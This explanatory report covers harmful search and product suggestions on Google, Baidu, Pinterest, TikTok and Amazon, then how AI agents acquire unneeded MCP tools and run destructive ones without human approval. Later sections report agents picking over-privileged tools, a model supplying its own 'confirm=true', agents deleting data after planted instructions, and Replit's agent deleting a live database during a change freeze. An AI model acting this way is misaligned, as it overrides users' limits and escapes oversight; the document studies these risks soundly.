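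Google offered no suggestions for the seven groups defined by sexual orientation. Baidu offered none for two of them and always changed the question for the other five. For example, it replaced the question about bisexual people with one about why "we" can't talk about bisexuality. Such changes were common for other groups too. In 53 percent of Google's suggestions and 41 percent of Baidu's, either the question was different or another group replaced the original one. The researchers treated these changes as possible signs of moderation, but they couldn't rule out that the suggestions simply reflected what users searched for.

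The researchers then used GPT-4 to classify the suggestions that kept to the question. In every category with any such suggestions, more than half were negative, except for Google's suggestions about nationalities. Baidu's suggestions about old people included "stubborn" and "stupid", and Google's about "females" included "materialistic" and "immature".

I would not read too much into "more than half", because people seldom ask why a group is so pleasant, so the wording of the question invites complaints. Negative suggestions also aren't always hostile. Google's suggestions for millennials included "lonely" and "poor", which a sympathetic person might well ask about. The gaps in Google's suggestions are better evidence. Google suggested nothing for gay people, and I find it hard to believe that no user had ever asked such a question about them, so Google had almost certainly decided to suggest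 nothing.

Google has said that its systems are designed to block suggestions that break its policies. If one gets through and somebody reports it, employees remove it and often use pattern-matching to catch close variants. According to Liu and colleagues, Baidu publishes no policy on its suggestions.

### Pinterest's filter

Filtering is difficult because the words in a query are a poor guide to its meaning. "Nude lipstick" is harmless, while "wake and bake" consists of innocent words but refers to marijuana. *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers at Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures, dealt with this by looking at what else people searched for in the same few minutes. Someone who searches for "one pot pasta" usually searches for other recipes too, while someone who uses "pot" to mean marijuana tends to search for other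 things to do with drugs.

The engineers started with 20 queries about drugs and used them to find 4,711 related ones. Then they went through sessions of between five and 20 searches by one person. They counted a session as drug-related for a given query if it contained at least three other queries from the expanded list. The score for each query was

(drug-related sessions + 1) / (all sessions containing the query + 30)

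and a query needed at least 0.1, and at least ten sessions, to count as being about drugs. The added numbers stop a rare query from scoring highly by accident. A query that appears once, in a drug-related session, scores 2/31, or about 0.06. One that appears in 40 sessions, 20 of them drug-related, scores 21/70, or 0.3.

This produced 15,670 queries about drugs, including slang and misspellings that no employee would have thought to list. People checked a sample of 2,000 and agreed that 1,986 were about drugs. Pinterest did the same for other unsafe subjects, collected more than a million unsafe queries, and used them to train a model that checks suggestions before users see them. The model cut unsafe suggestions by 90 percent compared with the previous filter. Pinterest also checked whether people used the site less, a possible sign that it was removing good suggestions too, and found that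 use changed by less than 1 percent.

Pinterest measured all of this itself and gave only the percentage, so a 90 percent fall could have left very few unsafe suggestions or a fair number. But the result suggests that a company can remove most of them without losing its users. It also shows that records of which things people do together, which produce harmful suggestions in the first place, can help to find them. Somebody has to name the subject first, though. Twenty queries about drugs lead to more queries about drugs, and won't turn up a danger that nobody at the company has thought of.

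### TikTok accounts with no history

In April 2025, researchers at Global Witness, a British campaign group, came across sexualised search suggestions on TikTok while working on something else. They told TikTok, which said it had acted immediately. When the researchers checked again in late July and early August, the suggestions were still appearing. Global Witness published its findings in October.

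The BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* describes four accounts in Global Witness's test of TikTok, whereas CNN's report by Nicolaci da Costa, *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*, counts seven. CNN also reports that Global Witness ran the first few tests before new British child safety rules took effect on 25 July, and the rest afterwards. The BBC's four accounts are probably the later tests, which would leave three earlier ones.

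The researchers set up each account on a factory-reset phone with no search history and gave the user's age as 13, the youngest that TikTok allows. They also switched on "restricted mode", a setting supposed to limit sexually suggestive content. On three of the seven accounts, sexualised suggestions appeared the first time the researcher clicked on the search bar. The researchers reached pornography on all seven accounts within a few clicks.

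These users hadn't searched for anything, so the suggestions presumably came from what other people were searching for. The BBC noted that some of those people were puzzled too, with one asking in a comment what was wrong with the app. The date of birth and restricted mode on these accounts both gave TikTok reason to be stricter, but either it didn't use them for suggestions or its filter failed. Evasion may explain part of the failure. According to The Christian Institute's *TikTok blasted for suggesting hardcore porn to 13-year-olds*, some suggestions used substitute words for pornography, which a simple list of forbidden words would miss, and people had hidden the explicit videos inside innocent ones.

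Seven accounts are enough to show that this could happen to a child, but too few to show how often it does. TikTok said it had removed content that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. According to the Christian Institute, another campaign group, TikTok removed more than 90 pieces of content and some of the suggestions that Global Witness had reported. TikTok added that it removes nine out of ten offending videos before anyone watches them, but that figure doesn't cover search suggestions.

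People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children from suicide, self harm* (2026) describes a further test in May 2026. The group is separate from Global Witness, but its executive director, Ava Lee, had been a Global Witness spokeswoman on the earlier tests. It set up four British accounts, again with an age of 13 and restricted mode on. It used two to search for terms about weight loss and then anorexia, and two for terms about sadness and then self-harm. On one of the accounts used for the self-harm searches, TikTok suggested a tutorial on self-harm as something "others have searched for".

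This is weaker evidence than the 2025 tests in one way, since the researcher had already searched for self-harm and TikTok based its suggestion on that search. But it is also more worrying, because a child who looks up self-harm may want comfort or company, and the suggestion offered instructions. TikTok didn't respond to the group's request for comment.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into TikTok on 16 July 2026. Its notice, *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), mentions harmful content and doubts about how TikTok works out users' ages, but not search suggestions. Ofcom expected to gather evidence for at least three months. TikTok said it was "confident" that it met its obligations (*TikTok's child safety measures*, 2026).

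### Goods that are dangerous together

Shops can generate pairings in a similar way. The software counts how often each pair of products appears together in past orders, then corrects for popularity so that common purchases such as batteries aren't recommended with everything. It leaves out goods that are unavailable or against the shop's rules and shows the best pairs on the product page, often with a button that puts both in the basket.

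The correction for popularity can rank rare products highly on little evidence. Imagine a million orders, of which 40 include product A. Of those 40, eight include batteries and 12 include product B. Batteries are in 5 percent of all orders, so buyers of A choose them only four times as often as buyers overall. But B is in just 500 of the million orders, so buyers of A choose it 600 times as often. Software that ranks by this ratio will put B next to A because of a dozen orders. Mahabal and colleagues warn that some common measures can give great weight to even a single occasion when two rare things appeared together.

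In September 2017, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's "frequently bought together" feature was grouping products that people could combine to make explosives. All of the products were legal to sell, and Amazon said it would review how its site presented them. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued at the time that the purchases behind these groupings came from hobbyists, not terrorists. That is quite likely, as there are many more hobbyists. But the software could not distinguish between the two and would have shown both the same list.

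The second case is worse because the harmful use was real. In 2022 members of the US Congress wrote to Amazon about a product that people had bought from the site and used to kill themselves. Lawyers for bereaved families who sued the company said Amazon had recommended other products alongside it that could help in a suicide. Amazon replied that the product, like many others, could be misused. The software could have learned the combination from earlier customers and suggested it to others who were suicidal.

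Checking products one at a time would not have caught either case, just as reading Solid Gold Bomb's word list would not have caught "Hit Her". A shop with a million products has about 500 billion possible pairs, but it displays only a few for each product. It would therefore need to check only a few million pairs, and it could start with products already known to be dangerous.

### Do suggestions only mirror users?

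Companies often defend their suggestions by saying that the suggestions reflect what users do. In a French case in 2010, Google's search box had suggested the French word for "scam" after the name of a training company. Google argued that users had caused the suggestion by searching for those words, but the court held Google responsible.

The defence has some merit. In 2016 Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil", and Hiemstra reports a finding by the data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz that people asked the question about 10 percent less often over the following 12 months. So roughly nine-tenths of the searches continued without the suggestion. The other tenth may have come from people who would never have asked if Google hadn't suggested the question. Comparing one year with the next can't settle this, because public interest in a subject rises and falls for other reasons, but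 it seems believable to me that most of the searches didn't depend on the suggestion and that some did.

However, Google's search box shows only the suggestions that the company allows. Google filters offensive suggestions about named people, and it showed no suggestions at all for the sexual orientation groups in the Milan study. A company also chooses whether to count clicks on its own suggestions. If it does, the log partly records what the company has been showing people.

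A search engine doesn't have to use search logs to make suggestions. Hiemstra made them from the clickable words in web links instead. He took links from about half a billion English pages, kept phrases that occurred at least 15 times, and tested them on real searches from 2006, using a scale on which 1 means that the right suggestion always comes first. When users had typed two words, links scored 0.415 and past searches scored 0.354. When users had typed only five letters, past searches did better, scoring 0.227 against 0.180 for links. The test used only 3.3 million different past queries, far fewer than Google must have, and Hiemstra didn't measure how many of the link suggestions were offensive. People can manipulate links too. Still, a company that uses search logs has chosen them over an alternative that works reasonably well.

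The case is much like Facebook's "Jew hater" category, where users supplied the words and the company listed them as an option. I think the mirror defence explains where a suggestion came from but doesn't excuse showing it, especially to an account registered as a 13-year-old's. The defence is stronger when removing the suggestion would also do harm. If a firm really is a fraud, showing "scam" after its name could save someone money, and a search engine that deletes every such suggestion protects fraudulent firms as well as honest ones.

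The defence is weakest for product pairings, because a dangerous pairing may show someone which second product to buy, while a nasty question in a search box shows them that other people have asked it.

Many chatbots suggest follow-up questions beneath their answers, which creates a newer version of the problem. A language model can write these questions itself. If one is harmful, the company may not be able to blame other users' searches, because users may never have asked that question before.

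## How do AI agents come to hold tools that nobody picked for them?

A person still has to act on a harmful follow-up question from a chatbot, but an agent can use any tool it has by itself. Many of those tools come from programs that convert one list into another, much as Solid Gold Bomb's script turned a dictionary into a list of shirts.

The original list usually describes a web service. Companies such as GitHub and Slack let outside programs use their services through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that the service accepts. Each type of request is an operation, such as "list the tickets" or "delete this ticket". An OpenAPI description lists the operations and their inputs in a standard format that software can read.

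These descriptions were meant for programmers. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft guide for people who run such services, explains that a programmer reads the documentation once and writes code that calls the API, whereas an agent works from the description every time it plans a step. An operation that the programmer would have ignored therefore remains available to the agent at every step.

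### Compiling the list

Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *From REST to MCP*, wrote a generator called AutoMCP-Baseline to see how far software could convert descriptions into MCP servers without help. It works in five steps:

1. **Parse.** The program opens the description, identifies the version of the format and finds the service's web address.
2. **Normalise.** It replaces cross-references with the full text they refer to, and fixes common faults such as two operations with the same identifier.
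3. **Extract authentication.** It finds out what kind of key or password the service requires and prepares a settings file with a blank for it.
4. **Generate.** For each operation, it writes a function that sends the request, works out the inputs and registers the result as a tool.
5. **Write out.** It saves the finished server and the settings file.

The fourth step doesn't test whether an agent should have the tool. It processes an operation that lists records the same way as one that erases them. A person only has to fill in the blank in the settings file.

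Suppose a support manager wants an agent to write a weekly summary of complaints and asks the IT department to give it "read access to tickets". The helpdesk software has ten operations. An administrator runs the generator on the software's description and gets ten tools.

| Operation | Tool | Needed for the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| GET /tickets | list_tickets | Yes |
| GET /tickets/search | search_tickets | Yes |
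| GET /tickets/{id} | get_ticket | Yes |
| GET /tickets/{id}/comments | list_comments | Yes |
| GET /customers/{id} | get_customer | No |
| POST /tickets | create_ticket | No |
| POST /tickets/{id}/comments | add_comment | No |
| POST /tickets/{id}/merge | merge_tickets | No |
| PATCH /tickets/{id} | update_ticket | No |
| DELETE /tickets/{id} | delete_ticket | No |

The manager asked for only the first four tools. The agent also got the other six because the generator takes just two inputs, a description and a folder for the results, so the administrator had nowhere to enter "read access".

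Nobody here decided that the agent should be able to delete tickets. The helpdesk's programmers included the operation because their customers sometimes need it, the manager only wanted to read tickets, and the administrator wanted a working server. Once the generator was running, the administrator chose only which key to put in the settings file. The department's usual key has full rights, so delete_ticket works. If the key were limited to reading, delete_ticket would still be on the list, but the helpdesk would refuse the request. Some services don't issue limited keys, and Gaikwad warns that a single fixed credential for a whole API is poorly suited to agents.

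Faulty descriptions sometimes stop unwanted tools from working. Mastouri and colleagues generated 8,890 tools from the descriptions of 77 APIs and tried 2,190 of them. About 76 percent worked at once, and most of the failures came from missing or incorrect authentication details. The researchers then used a program to correct each description against the company's documentation, which raised the figure to 94 percent. All 81 of the GitHub tools they tried failed before the repair and worked after it. Such repairs help developers, but they also enable any dangerous tools that the errors had disabled.

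### Does an unneeded tool matter?

An agent with a delete tool might never use it. But if a manager asks for a summary without duplicate tickets, the agent could misunderstand and delete the duplicates.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice of tools that could each complete a task, some with more authority than others. Many mainstream models chose a more powerful tool than they needed, or switched to one after a weaker tool failed temporarily. These were simulations with a few interchangeable tools, so they can't show how often this happens in an office.

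Warning labels help somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios of this kind. Stating each tool's privilege level in its description cut unnecessary choices of powerful tools by as much as 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Leaving the powerful tool off the list is more reliable, as long as no other tool can do the same thing.

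### What people leave out

Mastouri and colleagues also examined 116 official MCP servers from a catalogue that Anthropic maintained in July 2025. Two built a different set of tools for each user's configuration, so the researchers could not list their tools. Of the other 114, 87 worked entirely through an API that the company behind the server already had. In 80 of those 87, or 92 percent, every tool was a bare wrapper, which does little more than pass a request to the API and return the answer. The code in most official servers therefore does much the same job as AutoMCP-Baseline's.

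Developers usually turn far fewer operations into tools than a one-to-one generator would. The researchers could compare the tools on 42 of the servers with a published OpenAPI description. The median server exposed 19 percent of the available operations, and only five exposed them all. Slack's server had eight tools for more than 200 operations. GitHub's had 51 tools for over 600 operations, and a one-to-one generator would make 1,114 tools from the newer description that the researchers fed to their generator.

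The share of an API's operations that a server exposes depends largely on the API's size. The median server exposed 68 percent of operations for APIs with 25 or fewer, compared with 6 percent for APIs with more than 300. A developer whose API has ten operations may well expose all of them, including delete_ticket, without using a generator.

Developers were also selective about the kind of operation. They left out 93 percent of the operations that delete something, compared with 81 percent of those that only read and about 85 percent of all operations. The 93 percent figure alone therefore exaggerates their caution, but an operation that reads was still about three times as likely to become a tool as one that deletes. Developers left out operations for logging in, granting permissions, changing settings and managing users even more often, with the average server omitting roughly nine in ten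 or more.

Mastouri and colleagues conclude that developers were choosing deliberately. Safety may not have been the only reason, since a company building its first server will start with what customers ask for, and customers ask for lookups more often than deletions. Whatever their reasons, the developers considered which tools to include, a step that AutoMCP-Baseline lacks.

The study took its servers from a 2025 catalogue, and fewer developers now write servers unaided. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and found traces of AI coding assistants in the code histories of 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. A developer who asks an assistant to "build a server for our API" may get 40 tools and approve them all at once. Code histories can't show how carefully anyone reviewed the tools.

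Users also often can't choose which of a developer's tools they get. Of the 87 servers that worked entirely through an existing API, 64 gave users no way to turn individual tools off. Someone who installs one of these to look up a single figure also gets every other tool the company put in it.

### Trimming a generated list

Mastouri and colleagues gave the full version of their generator, AutoMCP, a filter that imitates some of developers' choices. It is based on the six kinds of operation that developers of official servers omitted most: authentication, authorisation, settings, user management, deprecated operations and deletions. The filter removes an operation only if all of its labels are on that list. An operation that deletes an invoice therefore remains, because it also has a label for billing, which is not on the list. This rule keeps useful operations that serve several purposes,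 but it makes the filter a poor safeguard against deletion.

AutoMCP then merges pairs of tools. For example, it would combine list_tickets and get_ticket into one tool that returns a single ticket if the agent supplies a ticket number and the whole list otherwise. The filter reduced the median number of tools per API from 73 to 60, and merging reduced it to 49. GitHub's list shrank by 325 but still had 789 tools.

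Merging tools makes a list easier to read without removing any of the agent's abilities, as when Meta folded narrow advertising interests into broader ones. It can also hide the ability to delete, as in GitHub's official server, where one tool for managing notification subscriptions can read, change or delete them, but the word "manage" doesn't specifically indicate deletion. In the helpdesk example, AutoMCP would produce nine tools instead of ten, and delete_ticket would still be one of them.

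FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers, turns every operation into a tool by default. Users can change this by writing rules, including ones that exclude operations. FastMCP applies the first rule that matches an operation, and according to its documentation, an operation that matches no rule becomes a tool. Someone who writes only exclusions has therefore made a blocklist, which still lets through every operation they didn't think to exclude. The administrator could have given the manager the four tools requested with two rules, one that makes tools from GET operations under "/tickets", followed by one that excludes everything else.

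Another framework, mcp-use, lets developers select operations by tag, a label in the OpenAPI description. If the helpdesk tagged its operations by subject, selecting "tickets" would still include delete_ticket unless the administrator excluded it.

A trimmed list can also grow again. As Gaikwad notes, changing the description changes the agent's tools. If the helpdesk's programmers add an operation that deletes all closed tickets, and the administrator regenerates the server, a blocklist that names only delete_ticket will not block the new tool. People who rely on another company's server may not know that it has changed. *MCPVerse* (2025), a test for agents that draws more than 552 tools from 65 servers, warns that its total may fluctuate because providers can add or withdraw tools at any time.

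### Several servers at once

When a user connects an agent to several servers, it holds the tools from all of them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers chosen at random from the official registry. Of the 195 that ran, the median server offered eight tools and the largest offered 300. Five servers of median size would therefore give an agent 40 tools, even if the user installed each server for only one of its tools.

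Some of these tools are likely to be destructive, meaning they can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, listed every tool in 40 code repositories for MCP servers and classed 319 of the 1,519 tools as destructive. At least 17 of the 40 repositories, or 42 percent, contained a destructive tool. The true share could be higher, because that count covers only repositories where an automatic search had missed destructive tools. But the researchers also found that their labels sometimes counted reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

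If a share p of servers has a destructive tool, the chance that a randomly chosen server has none is 1 − p. The chance that n independently chosen servers all have none is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them has a destructive tool is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.40, the chance that at least one server has a destructive tool is 64 percent for two servers, 78 percent for three and about 92 percent for five. A user who would hesitate to install a server with a destructive tool will probably end up with one anyway after installing a few servers for other reasons.

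The formula is only approximate because people choose servers to suit a job, rather than independently of one another. Stein found that 84 percent of servers had tools from only one field of work. A programmer's five servers may all edit files or run commands, while a researcher's five may only search and read.

Differences in which servers users choose from can greatly change how many users end up with a destructive tool. Suppose half of all users choose from a pool in which 70 percent of servers have a destructive tool, and the other half from a pool in which 10 percent do. The average is 40 percent. With five servers each, nearly all of the first group hold a destructive tool, but only 41 percent of the second group do. Across both groups the figure is 70 percent, compared with 92 percent if everyone chose from a pool at the average rate.

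About 58 percent of the servers in Stein's data had at least one "action tool", which is a tool that changes something outside the agent. Starting from this higher figure, the formula would give an almost 99 percent chance that at least one of five servers has such a tool. But this category is broader and includes tools that only add an entry to a calendar.

These figures all describe agents having a tool, not misusing it, although Yao and colleagues found that many applications run destructive tools without asking anyone first.

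### What two tools can do together

Combining servers can also give an agent abilities that aren't on any server's list of tools. Suppose one company's server has a tool that reads the user's calendar, and another company's server has a tool that looks up train times. An agent with both can work out which train the user needs to catch for Thursday's meeting. Neither company offered that service or could have provided it with its own tool alone.

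Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, treats such cases as rules with more than one condition. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, a discounted package becomes available only after an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and insurance. Spera defines the closure of a set of abilities, written cl, as everything that an agent can reach by applying the rules until they produce nothing new. If u and v together make f possible, and there are no other rules, then

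cl({u}) = {u}, cl({v}) = {v}, but cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

Suppose f is something an agent must never be able to do. Checking u and v separately finds nothing wrong, but an agent with both can do f. This deliberately minimal counterexample from Spera proves that checking tools one at a time cannot guarantee that a set of them is safe. It doesn't show how often real tools become unsafe when combined.

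*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real pair of this kind, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Both are ordinary office tools, but together they let an agent send a confidential document to a stranger. A person reading the tool list would find nothing called "leak documents", just as nobody can look up an audience by name if Meta's software assembled it without naming it.

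*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how common such pairs are. The researchers studied skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, from a public registry called ClawHub. They drew up ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of these combinations. Those 651 could form 211,575 pairs, and a scanner found a forbidden combination in 22 percent of them.

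Most of these were false alarms. The scanner looked for words and code patterns, so it could list an ability for a skill when the skill's instructions only mentioned it. The researchers checked 200 of the findings with help from two language models, and the results suggest that only about 18 percent of all findings were real risks. That is roughly 4 percent of all pairs, assuming that a pair matching several forbidden combinations is risky on either all of them or none.

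If four percent of pairs are risky, ten individually safe skills chosen at random from the registry would contain about two risky pairs on average, because ten skills form 45 pairs. The number of combinations rises quickly, and forty tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Real users don't choose at random, and an agent holding a risky pair may never misuse it. But someone who installs an eleventh skill is unlikely to compare it with the ten already there.

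The problem may grow as agents begin to build tools and pass them to other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes a "capability ratchet", in which later agents inherit the tools of earlier ones and rarely lose any. An agent could then hold a risky pair of tools that no user installed.

### The case for long lists

Generators are popular partly because a company that has spent years documenting its API can use one to get a server running almost immediately. Neon, a database company that makes its own MCP server, admits that the idea "is certainly appealing". Generating the server also keeps it up to date with the product. Charrier (2026), in *Stop building your product three times*, complains that companies build separate integrations for things their API already does, and that the versions stop matching. Although this is a vendor's blog post, the complaint is reasonable,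 since somebody has to update a hand-picked list whenever the product changes.

Coverage also matters to users. If a server exposes 19 percent of an API, customers who need something from the other 81 percent have to do it themselves or wait for the company to add it. The developers who chose the 19 percent could not have foreseen every task. For example, the support manager might see the same complaint five times in the first summary and ask the agent to merge the duplicates, which it could do that afternoon if it had all ten tools.

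Leaving out a narrow tool can make an agent more dangerous if a frustrated user gives it a broad one instead. An agent that can run any command on a computer doesn't need a delete_ticket tool to delete tickets. Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run code, made up 14 percent of published tools but came from servers with 45 percent of downloads. Some of those users may have wanted only a few actions that no narrower tool provided, though it's impossible to tell from downloads why people chose a server.

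Models also find it harder to choose from long lists of tools. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) gave agents based on 12 leading models 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools, and found that the main obstacle was finding the right tool. Mastouri and colleagues cite earlier tests in which performance fell by 7 to 85 percent as the number of tools grew. Newer models probably cope better, but FastMCP's own documentation recommends converting an API automatically only for prototypes, because models do significantly better with well-designed, curated servers. Thoughtworks' *Naive API-to-MCP conversion* (2025) advises against direct conversion altogether, partly for the same reason and partly because companies' internal APIs often expose sensitive data.

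Companies therefore have a commercial reason to shorten their tool lists, even if they don't care about safety. But a list trimmed for performance could easily keep delete_ticket, because its clear name and single input make it easy for a model to use.

Much of the benefit of a long list comes from having the tools ready. A company can keep that benefit by generating a tool for every operation but giving each agent only the few its task requires. When the manager asks for duplicates to be merged, the administrator can add one rule that allows merge_tickets, and the agent still can't delete anything.

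## Who is meant to ask before an agent uses a destructive tool?

Some jobs require an agent to delete things. If the support manager wants the agent to clear out spam, the administrator has to give it delete_ticket, and the obvious safeguard is for someone to approve each deletion. In MCP, either the host or the server can ask for that approval. Different developers usually write the two programs, so a destructive tool can run without approval if each developer expects the other's program to ask.

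### The host's prompt and the server's question

The user works in the host, so before the host passes on a call, it can show a prompt such as "The agent wants to run delete_ticket. Allow?" If the user says no, the call never reaches the server.

The server can ask through a feature called elicitation. It holds the call and sends a question to the host, which shows the question to the user and returns the answer. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server must either refuse the call or go ahead without an answer, and the MCP specification doesn't settle which. The server also can't detect whether the host has already asked.

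Servers can attach labels, called annotations, that mark a tool as destructive or read-only. An annotation protects the user only if the host checks it and asks the user before running a destructive tool.

In technical standards, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. According to the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. The November 2024 version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) has the same wording and also recommends that applications ask users for confirmation. Both versions let developers design the interaction however they like, so a host that never asks anyone goes against a recommendation but does not violate a requirement.

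Yao and colleagues found server developers who relied on the host to ask. According to the notes for a server that controls QGIS, a mapping program, the server skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Many hosts don't. Another server has a tool that deletes a whole database, which asks the user through elicitation but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. Four hosts, Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel, neither relay such questions nor show a prompt of their own by default, so an agent running in any of them can delete the database without anyone being told first.

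### What 1,000 servers do

Earlier studies looked at either servers or hosts. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, published in November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured both and worked out what happens when they are used together.

For the servers, the researchers started from 17,554 suitable code repositories in the official MCP registry and took the 200 most popular, plus 800 others at random. They read the code without running it. Their program, the extractor, found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 that looked destructive, for example because the name contained "delete" or "send". The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools for closer study. Two AI models classified each one independently and a third settled disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58.

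The researchers sorted destructive tools into five tiers, which the helpdesk's delete_ticket can illustrate.

| Tier | What the server does when the model calls delete_ticket | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Deletes the ticket. The tool has no destructive label. | 70% |
| T1 | Deletes the ticket. The tool has a destructive label. | 20% |
| T2 | Deletes the ticket once the call includes something the model can supply, such as "confirm=true". | 8.9% |
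| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise deletes the ticket. | 0.2% |
| T4 | Asks the user, and refuses if it can't get an answer. | 0.5% |

An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95 percent).

The T2 tools may look safer than they are. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, set "confirm=true" on its first attempt in 135 of 160 test runs, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user. The user had requested the deletion, so the model did no harm, but no person had confirmed it.

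Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. In 19 of them, 168 tools ask the user by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the question, 30 of these tools go ahead anyway, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

The researchers found a weakness in the 90 percent estimate when they checked their own extractor. In the 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full, it had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools, missing 83 percent. Developers had often registered the missed tools through a framework or generated them from a table, so the code didn't always match the extractor's patterns. The researchers added these tools to their estimate, which now depends heavily on those 40 repositories, though leaving out any one of the repositories with missed tools moves the figure only to between 87 and 91 percent. Among flagged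 tools alone, the share without server-side confirmation is roughly 70 percent, so most destructive tools lack it on either calculation.

### What the hosts do

The researchers also examined 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build their own agents. AI coding agents traced what each host does with an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, checked 20 of the hosts and agreed on all of them.

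By default, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all of the SDKs. Seven applications, such as VS Code and Gemini CLI, show a prompt before ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a language model. On the other 39 hosts, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference, because those that prompt would have done so anyway and the rest ignore the label. A careful server developer who adds the label may believe that it protects users, though most hosts ignore it.

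SDK makers have a reasonable defence, since a library has no screen and its makers can't know who will use the finished application. Twelve of the 16 let the programmer turn on approval or add a check before each call. But a programmer who doesn't know about the option will build an application that never asks for approval. When the researchers planted instructions in text that agents read, most of the low-cost models they tried deleted things the user hadn't asked them to delete.

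### When the two sides meet

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. Among pairs involving the 25 applications, nobody would have to approve it in 60.7 percent. The host prompted the user in 31.9 percent, and the server prompted the user in only about 3 percent. The 60.7 percent is close to the share of applications with no approval step (16 of 25, or 64 percent), so whether a person has to approve a call depends almost entirely on the host.

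The share also depends on which hosts the researchers chose. It fell to 47.5 percent when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. That is almost exactly what it would be if none of the seven ever let a destructive call through without approval. The researchers relied on documentation for these seven because they couldn't read the code.

Each application counts equally in both percentages, regardless of how many users it has, and users can change the defaults in either direction, so neither percentage measures how often users face an unapproved deletion. If most people use applications that prompt for approval, far fewer than half may be exposed.

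### What would close the gap?

The researchers recalculated the results for the 25 applications under three possible changes. "Harmless" here describes tools the extractor flagged that proved not to be destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses destructive tool | User has to approve harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
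| Every host prompts unless an annotation marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions achieves little because so few servers send any. Prompting for every tool not marked safe achieves much more and fits the specification, which treats a tool without annotations as destructive. The remaining 5.4 percent comes from destructive tools whose developers appear to have labelled them read-only or non-destructive. That figure covers only flagged tools, and including the missed tools raises it to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 hosts. The method also relies on honest annotations, and the specification warns hosts not to trust annotations from servers they have no reason to trust.

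The last change in the table follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a system should deny access unless somebody has granted it. A design mistake will then usually make the system refuse something it should have allowed, and a user will complain. A system that allows everything by default can go wrong for years without anyone noticing, as Facebook's advertising menu did.

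Applying the principle strictly to MCP servers, though, would make most destructive tools unusable. Servers would refuse in 71 percent of pairs, mainly because most hosts can't relay the question. Some of those refusals would be unnecessary, because the host would already have obtained the user's approval but the server can't detect it. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a way for a host to declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server could refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

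### Prompts that nobody reads

Prompting by default can interrupt users with many unnecessary requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmless calls and two destructive ones a day, and the host prompts for 82.6 percent of the harmless calls. The user sees about 85 prompts a day, and only two of them matter. This is a rough illustration, because the researchers counted pairs of tools and hosts, not calls, and included only harmless tools that had looked suspicious. But a user who sees that many prompts might soon click "Allow" without looking, or choose "always allow" to stop them.

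The deletion would then have a named approver, but that person would have considered it no more than an employee who ticks "select all" considers each of the ten thousand rows they publish. Yao and colleagues checked whether an application makes somebody decide, not whether that person reads the question. They cite research on browser security warnings when discussing the drawbacks of frequent prompts, but they didn't test users themselves. Their figures therefore can't show how much of the gap between 60.7 and 5.4 percent would turn into real protection.

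Hosts could drop some approval prompts with little loss. If server developers marked harmless tools as read-only, hosts could safely run them without asking. A host could also ask once about a batch ("Delete these 40 spam tickets?") and show the list, which would give the user something worth reading. If the helpdesk kept deleted tickets for 30 days, users could restore them, so approving each deletion would hardly matter.

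### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

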